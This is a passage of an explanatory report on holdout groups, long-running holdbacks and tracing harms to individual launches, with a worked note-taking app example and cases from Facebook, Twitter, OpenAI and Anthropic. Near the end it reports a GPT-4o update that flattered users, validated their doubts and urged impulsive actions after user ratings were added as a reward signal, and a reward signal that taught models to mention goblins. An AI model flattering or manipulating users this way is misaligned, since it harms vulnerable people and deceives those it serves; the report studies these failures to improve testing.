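Leaks make the harm look smaller than it is, and they need a separate check because they don't change the group sizes. The team can search its records for users in the holdout group who received any covered feature. If 10% of the group had received the full new version, the measured log change would fall from 0.87 to 0.74. If one team forgot the exclusion for 40 average launches, about 0.18 of the total would go unmeasured.

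Some leaks don't show up in these records. Spotify gives the example of a friend whose use of a new feature changes what a person in the holdout group sees. If a new sharing feature let users accidentally overwrite each other's notes, some people in the holdout group would lose notes too, and the comparison would subtract their losses from the total instead of adding them.

Statsig recommends checking the results about once a month, since a fault that affects 1% of users can go unnoticed until the end and ruin the whole period. These checks should look for faults. If the team also declares harm whenever a monthly result is significant at the 5% level, six checks on separate data give about a one in four chance of a false alarm.

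### Releasing the group and starting again

When the comparison is finished, the company gives the group all the launched features and picks a new group, so the same people do not miss out every time. It has to create the new group before the old one ends. In Spotify's schedule, the company creates the next quarter's group around day 50, as soon as it plans a test that could run past the end of the quarter. That test excludes both groups, which do not overlap. The final comparison starts on day 91 and ends on day 121, when everyone in the first group gets the changes.

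Each new group starts from the current product, so the baseline still moves, but every quarter instead of with every launch. The company can estimate the yearly total by adding up the quarterly results. The winner's curse does not affect this sum as long as the company includes every quarter, whatever the result. For the note-taking team, the sum of four quarters would have a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.071 for one group held out all year. The sum also misses any harm that a launch causes after its quarter has ended.

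### What companies do and what they have found

Published descriptions of how companies use holdout groups are broadly similar. Statsig and GrowthBook describe the practices at Facebook and Twitter, and Spotify and Etsy describe their own.

| Company | Share of users held out | Period | How it measures the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1–5% | Six months | Compares the group with users who got the launches |
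| Twitter | 5% or less | Six months | Makes the same comparison during the next quarter |
| Spotify | Typically 1–5% | A quarter, then 3–4 weeks | Gives half the group all the changes |
| Etsy | 8% | A quarter, then several weeks | Gives half the group all the changes |

Kufluk describes a variation at Twitter, where, after a successful test, the company launched the feature to 90% of users and kept the two 5% test groups as they were for a quarter or two. It could also combine several tests in one such group, because gains did not always add up. Kufluk says two changes that each raised "favorites" by 10% could together raise them by only 10%.

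Few companies have published how their summed estimates compare with a holdout result. Etsy, for example, monitors the gap but gives no figure. The clearest figure comes from GrowthBook, which reports second-hand that Airbnb's sum was twice the holdout result, and still 1.3 times the holdout result after a correction for selection. The remaining gap could come from an imperfect correction, effects that faded or interactions. Martini's rules of thumb, which have no data behind them, are that a holdout result of 80% of the sum is a reason to celebrate and that 20% means something is probably wrong with the testing process.

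Spotify makes the stronger claim that holdout groups have revealed cases in which individually positive experiments had a negative combined effect over several months. It gives no figures and doesn't name the features or metrics, so outsiders can't judge how often this happened or how large the effects were. Spotify attributes these cases to interactions. Martini also reports that series of apparent successes have sometimes harmed key metrics, but considers unexpected interactions rare and tiny. The winner's curse is another possible explanation.

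Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, but they explicitly exclude measuring the combined effect of many changes. The published comparisons also use metrics that companies want to raise, such as revenue, for which the sum of the individual launches' measured effects is usually too high. For a harm metric, that sum can have the wrong sign, as the note-taking team's did.

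## Running a holdback for months or years

A holdout group measures the combined effect of a series of launches. To measure the lasting effect of one feature, a company can run a holdback, which withholds that feature from randomly chosen users after everyone else has received it. Over months or years, a holdback can reveal harms that appear too late for a two-week test. But a harmful feature can look safe in a holdback if the people it harms stop using the product.

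### Why effects change after two weeks

Suppose the note-taking app launches a tidying assistant that merges duplicate notes and occasionally deletes the wrong one. Early curiosity can inflate the two-week result, a problem called a novelty effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) also describes the reverse, a primacy effect, in which use grows as people adopt a new feature.

Users' habits also change. After three months without trouble, many stop checking what the assistant has merged, and a wrong deletion goes unnoticed until it is too late to undo. Other losses simply take longer to discover, since someone who opens their tax notes once a year will not find out within two weeks that the notes are gone.

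People also change what they ask AI chatbots for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a constructed example of two models that draft emails. They do equally well on routine emails, but the newer one produces usable drafts for 70% of difficult emails, against 30% for the older one. Because the newer model's first drafts are so good, most of its users move on to difficult emails, while users of the older model stick to routine ones. In the second round, the newer model therefore produces a smaller share of usable drafts overall, 72% against 83%, and an A/B test would favour the older model even though it is worse. Similarly, a harm metric could rise over time because users trust an assistant with riskier work, even if the assistant became no worse at any task. Li recommends reporting the mix of tasks along with the results for each type.

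Complete reversals of an effect seem to be rare. Most experts at the workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues did not think them a common problem, and in 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months is still short, though, and companies tend to stop tests that go badly, so they have few long records of harmful changes. The workshop paper also lists several cases in which the effect changed a great deal:

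| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
| Facebook applies fewer quality rules to some users' feeds | Views rise by about 0.4% after a month | Activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | Watch time falls by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |
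| Pinterest adds notification badges | Daily users rise by 7% | The rise shrinks to 2.5% |
| Pandora changes how many ads it plays | Effect after two months | More than twice as large after a year |

In the first three cases, a team relying on the early figure would have preferred the version that people used less in the long run.

Even an effect that never changes direction can be hard to see early. On social media, a change to content ranking can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily visitors. If the effect grows exponentially toward its final size, its average over the first two weeks is about 15% of the final effect. A lasting 20% rise in lost notes that built up at this speed would average about 3% over those two weeks, which the note-taking team's test would almost never flag.

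### Giving both groups the same product again

Running a test for longer does not by itself show how users have changed, because the direct effect of a feature also varies with the season and with other updates. This variation can be larger than the slow change in users' behaviour. Google's search advertising team faced this problem when it wanted to know whether people who saw many poor ads learned to ignore ads altogether.

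Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this problem by changing the experiment's design. Both groups start with the same product, so the team can check that they behave alike. One group then gets the changed product for several months while the other keeps the current one. Finally, both groups get the same product again. Because they now see the same thing, any remaining difference between them must come from what they experienced earlier.

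This method gives no result until the months of treatment are over. To follow the change as it happens, the team added another comparison group, picked anew each day from a large pool of users who normally have the old product. This group and the long-term group both see the changed product that day, but only the long-term group is used to it.

Google's users learned from the ads they saw, becoming less willing to click on ads after poor ones and more willing after good ones. In ten experiments, their willingness moved towards a new level along similar curves. Partly because of these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, whereas a short test might have supported showing more. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business.

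The note-taking team could use the same idea on its tidying assistant. Suppose that six months after launch, 2.0 in 1,000 long-time users of the assistant lose a note in two weeks. The team now gives the assistant to a random half of the holdback, and 1.3 in 1,000 of these new users lose a note, compared with 1.05 in 1,000 in the half that still has no assistant. The total effect is 0.95 per 1,000 (2.0 − 1.05). Of that, 0.25 (1.3 − 1.05) is the effect on new users, and 0.70 (2.0 − 1.3) comes from six months of use.

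The 0.70 may come from users who stopped checking the merges, or from six months of wrong links that the assistant stored between notes. If the team clears the stored links for a random half of the long-time users, any extra losses that remain in that half probably come from users' habit of not checking the merges.

### When harmed users leave

All of these comparisons fail if the feature drives away the people it harms. Suppose the holdback and the comparison group each have 100,000 users, including 2,000 who are vulnerable because they keep their only copy of important notes in the app. Each month, the harm happens to 50% of the remaining vulnerable users who have the feature and 25% of those who don't, and everyone harmed leaves.

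| Month | New harms with the feature | New harms without it | Total harmed with the feature | Total harmed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 375 | 1,500 | 875 |
| 3 | 250 | 281 | 1,750 | 1,156 |
| 5 | 63 | 158 | 1,938 | 1,525 |
| 7 | 16 | 89 | 1,984 | 1,733 |

In month seven, the feature group has 2,000 × 0.5⁷, or about 16, new harms, and the other group has 2,000 × 0.75⁶ × 0.25, or about 89. By then the feature has harmed 251 more people in total, but its group has few people left who could still be harmed. A team that looked only at that month would wrongly conclude that the feature prevents more than four-fifths of the harm.

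The team should therefore count everyone assigned from the start, including people who have left, and count as harmed everyone who has suffered the harm since the first day. Correcting only the group total isn't enough, because dividing the month-seven harms by the original 100,000 users would still give 16 against 89.

The monthly totals are worth plotting because the gap between the two groups also changes. It peaks at 625 in month two, then narrows as the slower harm reaches the group without the feature. By the end, nearly all the vulnerable people in both groups have been harmed, but on average the harm came in month two with the feature and month four without it.

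With numbers this extreme, any test would detect the harm in the first weeks. If the harm were milder, an ordinary test and a check of new harms at the end of the year could both miss it. Suppose the feature harms 10% of the remaining vulnerable users each month, against 8% without it. In the first two weeks, about 103 people are harmed with the feature and 82 without it, a difference of only 1.5 standard errors. In month twelve, the feature group has slightly fewer new harms, 63 against 64. Over the whole year, 1,435 people are harmed with the feature and 1,265 without it, a difference of more than three standard errors.

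Companies often average over active users instead. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, simulated a streaming service that starts showing ads between programmes. Clicks per active user rose at first and then returned to normal, so the ads appeared harmless. But the ads also drove people away, and the users' total value fell. The researchers built these departures into the simulation, so it shows how the error arises but not how common it is.

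Their solution is to weight each group's average by the share of its users who are still active, so that someone who has left counts as zero. This works for clicks, which a company wants more of, but it has the wrong effect for a harm such as lost notes, because a user who left after losing everything would count as someone who no longer loses notes.

### Facebook's users without ads

Facebook has kept ads out of some users' news feeds since 2013, in one of the longest known holdbacks. The group held 0.5% of users when Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues studied it in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025). A formula uses each account's user ID to assign it permanently to either the ad-free group or the group that sees ads. New accounts keep joining both groups, so neither consists only of long-time users.

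Brynjolfsson and colleagues wanted to know how much ads reduce the value of Facebook to its users. In spring 2022 they surveyed users in 13 countries and offered each one a randomly chosen amount, from $5 to $100, to deactivate their account for a month. Some of those who accepted would really receive the offer, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. They emailed offers to 381 people, and 113 of them stayed off Facebook for the month and received the money.

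From the answers of 53,083 participants, they estimated the price at which half of users would give up access:

| | Users without ads | Users with ads |
|---|---|---|
| Median price for a month without Facebook | $31.95 | $31.04 |
| Time spent on Facebook | Baseline | 9.4% lower |

The difference in price was not significant. The study had 80% power to detect a difference of $3.18 a month, about 10% of the price. The 95% interval for the ads' effect on Facebook's value to users runs from a loss of $3.06 a month to a gain of $1.25. The typical user's loss could therefore have been considerable, but not much more than $3 a month. Facebook's average revenue per user worldwide was, by coincidence, also $3.18 a month at the time, so the ads could have cost users almost as much as they earned the company. In the US and Canada, revenue was about $16 per user, much more than the possible loss.

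The difference in time spent was highly significant, so the result of the same holdback looks different depending on the metric. Less time on Facebook is not necessarily worse for users, who may have followed an ad to something they wanted. The ads might also have replaced more engaging posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension and found an effect in the same direction, with time on the platform increasing by 6% when the extension hid 82% of ads.

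The survey reached only active users, so it broke the rule of counting everyone from the start. If ads had driven away the people who hated them most, the remaining users would have seemed content. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by comparing how long participants in each group had been on Facebook. The median was more than 11 years, and it was 11 days longer in the group with ads, which is some evidence that ads had not driven many people away. A more direct check would compare what share of all accounts ever assigned to each group are still active.

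The long membership also means more than half of the participants had joined Facebook before the experiment began in 2013. Facebook must have assigned them to the experiment after they joined, so some may have seen ads in their feeds before they were assigned. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the study.

### Twitter's users without the ranked timeline

Twitter, now X, used to show posts from the accounts people followed, newest first. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old timeline. Twitter compared them with users who had personalised ranking to improve the ranking, and a few years later researchers used the same comparison to study politics.

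*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users. The researchers measured how many people in each group saw posts by 3,634 accounts of elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Canada, for example, ranking increased the reach of Conservative posts by 167% and of Liberal posts by 43%. They found no evidence that ranking favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties.

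No individual launch test would have answered this question, because it concerned the effect of four years of ranking changes on something product teams were not trying to improve. An old holdback group can help measure a harm that nobody thought to measure at the start, if the company kept the right records.

The long period also made the comparison harder to interpret. Twitter kept changing its ranking, partly in response to the experiment, so the result describes the ranking of 2020 rather than the feature launched in 2016. Facebook's ads also changed over nine years. Twitter users in the comparison group could also switch ranking off, which probably made the difference smaller.

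To measure effects that persist after a feature is switched off, a company needs people who never had the feature. Twitter could not have recreated the old timeline's effects by switching ranking off for a few people in 2020. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a later randomised study, found that switching the ranked feed on shifted users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not have the reverse effect. People had followed new accounts while the ranked feed was on, and they kept seeing posts from those accounts after it was switched off.

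### Spillover and second accounts

Huszár and colleagues also point out that people on the old timeline saw posts that users of the ranked timeline had shared. This spillover probably made the two groups look more alike than they would have if one had been fully isolated.

Spillover can hide a harm completely. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a new design for replying to Facebook stories, short posts by users. Tests that randomised individual viewers found no effect on the people who posted stories, because each poster received replies from viewers in both groups. The company then randomised clusters of connected people, so that most of a person's viewers had the same design, and found a 1.2% drop in the number of active posters who received any feedback.

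An AI agent that sends email raises the same problem. If it sends private notes to the wrong people, the recipients may be in either group, so their complaints will be about equally common in both. The company would find the harm more easily by recording it under the sender's group, and could also randomise whole workplaces, as with shared editing.

People who change accounts cause a different error. Facebook's formula assigns accounts, not people, so someone in the 0.5% without ads who opens a second account has a 99.5% chance of seeing ads there. In the note-taking app, a person who closes an account after losing notes and later opens a new one would look like one user who left and another who was never harmed. Where the law and the user's choices allow it, the company should link the two accounts and keep counting the person in the original group. If it must delete the records of people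 who leave, it can first save each group's monthly totals.

### What a long holdback costs

The group without ads may have cost Facebook about $46 million a month. Facebook had about 2.9 billion users in 2022, so 0.5% is about 14.5 million people, at $3.18 each. The true loss is probably smaller, because advertisers could spend that money to reach other users.

Most companies give up less revenue, but they have to keep the old version working, as with a holdout group. People may also object to losing a tool they rely on, and some now refuse to work without AI. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies therefore tend to reserve long experiments for their most important changes. Small launches that together cause a large harm are unlikely to get their own holdbacks.

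### The ethics of withholding and continuing

Withholding a feature from some users is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps. Users in the holdback group keep a version that was acceptable before the launch, and what the company learns can protect everyone else. Choosing them at random also means the company doesn't have to decide whose interests matter less. But these users usually haven't agreed to take part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in a 2024 draft that Facebook's users do not know whether they are in the group without ads. If a feature turns out to be valuable, the holdback group may go without it for years.

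Critics have raised concerns about consent in a Facebook experiment from January 2012, in which researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether this would change their emotions. According to *Experiments in Social Media* (2019), no independent ethics board approved the experiment, and the researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. *Beyond the EULA* (2017) objects that most users did not know Facebook filtered their feeds, so they could do nothing to protect themselves. It adds that the internal review process Facebook later adopted mostly aims to benefit the company.

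Companies have a reasonable argument against telling each person which group they are in, because knowing could change how people behave. But a company can say publicly that it runs long holdbacks and let people leave them. It should still count people who leave the holdback as part of it, for the same reason it should count those who leave the product.

A company can reduce the risk to users by withholding a protection only briefly. Meta uses *integrity holdouts*, which delay action against a small sample of posts that break its rules, to measure what enforcement achieves. It limits the delay to seven days and never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation. These limits protect users but prevent Meta from measuring harms that develop slowly. Facebook's test of feeds with fewer quality rules ran for two years, and after the first month the weaker rules still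 appeared to increase activity.

When a launched feature is suspected of causing harm, most of the people at risk are outside the holdback. The reasons to continue are that early signals are often false alarms, removing a useful feature also hurts people, and some harms only become clear with time. But every extra month of measurement exposes more people. If the app in the example of departing users had 20 million users and the same share of them were vulnerable, the feature would harm about 100,000 extra people in its first month.

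If a holdback suggests that a feature is causing harm, the company can enlarge the holdback instead of ignoring the signal or withdrawing the feature. Turning the feature off for a random half of its users would protect them immediately and make the comparison much more precise, although it would not undo harm they had already suffered. The company should also decide before launch how much harm, and how severe, would make it turn the feature off for everyone. For irreversible harm, such as the permanent loss of people's work, the threshold should be low enough that the company sometimes withdraws a feature that later proves safe.

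## Tracing a measured harm to its launches

At the end of the year, the note-taking team's holdout comparison shows that lost notes have risen 2.4-fold. It doesn't show which launches are responsible, because the holdout group went without all 193 of them. The team can return to an older version without knowing the cause, or switch launches off in new experiments and see when the losses fall. These experiments work well if a few launches caused most of the losses, but if every launch contributed a little, the experiments stop being informative long before the team has narrowed the search to a single launch.

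### Rolling back

A rollback returns all users to an earlier version. It is a sensible first step when the harm is severe or permanent, because finding the cause can take weeks and people would keep losing notes in the meantime.

Companies usually roll back only the latest release, which works if that release caused the harm. After 193 similar launches, undoing the last one removes about half a percent of the accumulated log change. The team would have to return to the middle of the year to bring lost notes down to about 1.5 per 1,000, and to the start of the year to bring them down to 1.0. That version still works, because the 200,000 people in the holdout group use it every day. But returning to it would take away a year of features that had passed tests of their benefit from 20 million people, might leave them unable to open notes made with those features, and would not recover the notes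 already lost.

### Switching off one feature

If the team suspects a particular launch, it can run a reverse test, which switches that feature off for a random group of current users and leaves it on for another. With 200,000 users per group, about 955 in each would lose a note over four weeks if the feature were harmless. The standard error of the log change is √(2/955), or 0.046, so the test has 80% power only if the feature raised lost notes by 14% or more.

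The average launch raised them by 0.45%. If the team ran a reverse test on all 193 launches, it would expect about five to look significantly harmful by chance even if none were harmful. Reverse tests therefore suit launches the team has a specific reason to suspect, such as the tidying assistant, whose errors accumulate after the original two-week test. Even then, the result can understate the harm, because wrong links the assistant has already stored stay in place when the team switches it off.

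### Removing components one at a time

Engineers can often search for the cause faster by running the product on a fixed set of recorded tasks, then removing one component and running the tasks again. AI developers call this an ablation. Engineers can repeat the tasks many times, so random error matters less than in a test on users. The method finds only harms that the recorded tasks can trigger.

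Reverting one launch at a time can also be misleading. Suppose two launches each suppress the warning shown before a note is deleted. Reverting either one alone doesn't bring the warning back, because the other still suppresses it, so neither appears to have caused the harm.

Interactions cause the opposite error. In the earlier example of an assistant that can send email and run overnight, each ability alone adds 0.1 points to the complaint rate and the two together add 0.5. Removing either one from the assistant that has both lowers the rate by 0.4 points, so the two launches appear to account for 0.8 points of harm when the total is 0.5.

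*Multi-level analysis of compiler induced variability and performance tradeoffs* (2018) addresses the related problem of finding every part of a program that makes its results vary when engineers compile it in different ways. It counts a part as benign only if adding it to any combination of the other parts leaves the result unchanged. This definition catches both launches that suppress the warning. Practical methods search only some of the combinations, because even 20 launches would require checking more than half a million for each launch.

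### Splitting the launches in halves

Programmers use bisection to quickly find one faulty change among many. As *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes it, they start with an old version that works and a new one that fails, and test the version in the middle. If it fails, the fault came in during the first half of the changes, and otherwise during the second. They repeat this on the half that contains the fault until one change remains. With 193 launches, this takes at most eight tests. *BISCEPTER* improves on bisection by estimating how likely each change is to have caused the fault and splitting the changes so that each side has about half of the total probability.

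If one launch had caused the entire rise in lost notes, the team could use the same method on users. In a two-week test with 200,000 users per group, about 477 people would lose a note with the launch and 200 without it, a difference of ten standard errors. If every launch has its own switch, the team can run all eight tests at once. It gives each launch an eight-digit binary number and creates one group of users for each digit. It switches off every launch whose first digit is 1 for the first group, every launch whose second digit is 1 for the second group, and so on. The harmful launch's number has a 1 in each position where the group's losses fall and a 0 in the others.

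Statisticians use sequential bifurcation when several launches are harmful and the results are noisy. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), a review of methods for finding the few factors that matter among many, the experimenter splits a group further only if a statistical test shows that the group has an effect. Putting the most suspicious launches in their own small group lets the experimenter rule out the rest sooner. If a harmful launch and a helpful one in the same group cancel out, the experimenter may drop both.

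These methods save effort when most candidates are harmless. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) illustrates a newer version with an example of 80 factors, only five of which matter, where the procedure eliminates 64 inactive factors. In the running example, however, hardly any launch has exactly zero effect, and the harm may be spread over all the launches.

### When every launch did a little

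Suppose that each of the 193 launches added the same 0.0045 to the log rate of lost notes. The team removes half of them from a random group of 200,000 users and counts for four weeks. About 618 people lose a note, compared with 955 in a group that keeps every launch. The log difference is 0.435 and its standard error is √(1/955 + 1/618), or 0.052, so the effect is 8.4 standard errors. The other half of the launches would give the same result, so the team tests smaller groups:

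| Launches removed | Users who lose a note in four weeks | Standard errors after two weeks | Standard errors after four weeks | Chance of a significant result after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (about 96) | 618 | 6.0 | 8.4 | Over 99% |
| A quarter (48) | 768 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 99% |
| An eighth (24) | 856 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 64% |
| A sixteenth (12) | 904 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 22% |

The search becomes unreliable at groups of 24. If the team tested all eight such groups, about five would show a significant effect. The team might blame only those five, although all eight did the same damage. With groups of 12, most tests would show no significant effect.

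Adding users narrows the search slowly, because halving the size of each group of launches multiplies the total number of users needed by eight. Each group then has half the effect, so its test needs four times as many users, and there are twice as many groups to test. Sixteen groups of 12 launches would need 12.8 million users, most of the app's 20 million, to give results as clear as those from the eight groups of 24. Groups of six would need about 100 million. To detect the effect of a single average launch with 80% power, each group of users would need to contain about 160 million people.

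Tracing is more useful when launches differ in their effects, as they do in the running example. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the totals of random groups of 24 have a standard deviation of about 0.10 around an average of 0.11. One of the eight groups might do no harm. The two groups with the most measured harm would typically account for about half of the accumulated log change, so rolling back those two, a quarter of the launches, would reduce lost notes from 2.4 to about 1.6 per 1,000. The team still would not know which of those 48 launches were harmful, and would roll back some harmless ones too.

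### Remedies for a whole group

If the team can trace harm only to groups of launches, its remedies have to apply to whole groups. It can compare what each group adds, such as extra notes written, with the notes that group loses, and remove the groups that give the least benefit for their harm. Groups are easier to remove or repair if they are formed by area, such as syncing or editing, rather than at random, because later launches often depend on earlier ones in the same area and one team of engineers can repair them together.

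A general safeguard may work better than removing any of the launched features. The app could keep deleted notes in a recoverable bin for 30 days, or ask for confirmation before any deletion, whichever launch led to it. To bring lost notes back to 1.0 per 1,000, the safeguard would have to prevent 58% of current losses. A test with 200,000 users per group would easily detect a reduction that large, even though it could not identify which launches caused the losses.

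### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to roll back a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had looked good separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

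Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the winning version, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to return each day. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

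A larger A/B test would not have prevented the mistake, because the test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and flattery can improve all three. The flattery that made the update harmful also helped it win the test, which is an extreme case of a positive correlation between benefit and harm.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Some users complained almost at once. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

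The rollback restored only the previous version, GG, which dated from late March and was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, but the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which may have been true compared with HH. Users who complain about a sudden change are comparing the product with last week's version, so a successful rollback can leave earlier drift in place.

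Complaints also miss people who welcome the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. They report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, but they do not establish how many of these cases any particular update caused.

OpenAI changed its process in several ways:

- Problems with model behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good.
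- The release process will include evaluations for sycophancy.
- Some updates will go through an additional trial with volunteers.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The evidence does not settle whether the changes interacted. OpenAI blamed their combination, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams identified one change as the cause, the heavy weight on conversations that users had liked. Component removal could help decide between these explanations, but for a trained model it requires retraining without each change, which takes far more work than switching off a feature. In either case, OpenAI was dealing with a few changes in one update, and the effect was large enough for users to notice within two days.

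### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic had a harder search in spring 2026, when users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Launched | Undone or fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
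| Cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| Told the model to keep its text short | 16 April | 20 April | Worse coding |

Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so two users could accurately describe different symptoms, and the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration. For a few days in mid-April, none of the three changes was active.

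With the first change, Anthropic deliberately gave up a little intelligence for speed, as a team accepts a small loss when it sets a non-inferiority margin. Long reasoning had sometimes made the program appear frozen, and in the company's tests medium effort was only slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users turned out to weigh intelligence and speed differently than the company had.

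The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made the program clear it again at every turn after that. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug went unnoticed in human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One concerned how an internal version of the system queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anyone looking for a fault by switching launches on and off needs to know which other experiments the test users are in, because one of them may hide the fault.

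Anthropic found the third fault by removing components. The fault involved an instruction telling the model to use no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. It attributed the damage to that line in combination with other changes to the instructions, so testing the line alone might not have revealed the problem.

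Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes these instructions, and it continues to remove lines to measure their effects. Changes that might make the model less capable will spend longer in testing and reach users gradually. More staff will use the exact version customers have.

Users' reports allowed Anthropic to find the faults, and some users investigated the problems in detail themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of this analysis, but the symptoms closely match the faults.

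InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which three overlapping faults in August and September 2025 at first looked like normal variation. In both cases, the harm came from a few identifiable faults, not a long series of tiny harms.

### Looking in the right slice

Faults that affect only some sessions are hard to see in an average. Suppose that 5% of sessions resume after a long pause, and a bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 58,000 sessions per group by the usual formula. A comparison limited to resumed sessions needs about 200 per group.

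OpenAI used this approach to explain why its models had begun to mention goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and grew again with later models. The company divided the responses by the personality users had chosen and found that the "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Engineers then checked the reward signals and found that the one for that personality favoured answers mentioning such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

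Retiring the personality in March 2026 did not end the habit. Training had already spread it to responses without the personality, and GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Mentions rose again in that model, which had never offered the personality, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming agent. Switching off the responsible feature may therefore not undo what an AI model has learned from it.

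### Complaints without a main cause

Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* reports that many investigations into slowdowns go unsolved in the company's project-tracking software, where thousands of code and feature-flag changes go live every day.

The AI case closest to diffuse harm concerns Codex. Users increasingly reported that it had become worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although the company's main metrics showed no obvious problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team searched for the cause. The team moved all staff to the setup that customers used and removed over 60 feature flags to reduce the number of possible causes. It also compared successive versions of the program and two months of changes to the model's instructions.

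The team found several problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, accuracy fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions made answers switch language midway. People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, which made their setups more complex. Tibo attributes the complaints to a combination of such problems and shifts in behaviour. Nobody measured the combined effect of these few causes against an old version.

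The team also missed a fault. On 30 September, OpenAI added a security precaution that removed settings some programs need to find their software libraries. An outside developer, johnzfitch, traced the fault in January 2026 and gives its timeline in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. OpenAI then removed the precaution and acknowledged in its published note, *fix*, that the missing settings could cause "significant performance issues". The fault cannot explain complaints from mid-September, before the precaution was added. Still, a search that finds no large cause is only weak evidence that the harm is diffuse, because the search may have missed one.

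### Many tiny harms at Meta

Users exposed the faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code because their experience changed abruptly. Users could not have noticed the rise in lost notes, because a typical user would lose a note about once in 38 years at the old rate and about once in 16 years at the new one. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that this kind of harm is absent. The AI cases were all discovered through complaints or employees' reports, so they cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

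Better evidence that many tiny harms occur comes from data on computing resources. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta looks for changes that make its software use more processing power. One of its platforms has about 800 such regressions a year, with a median increase of 0.048%. About a tenth of them add only 0.005% to 0.01% each, but together these would have wasted an estimated 4,000 servers if Meta had not caught them. Extra processing is easier to measure than harm to people, however.

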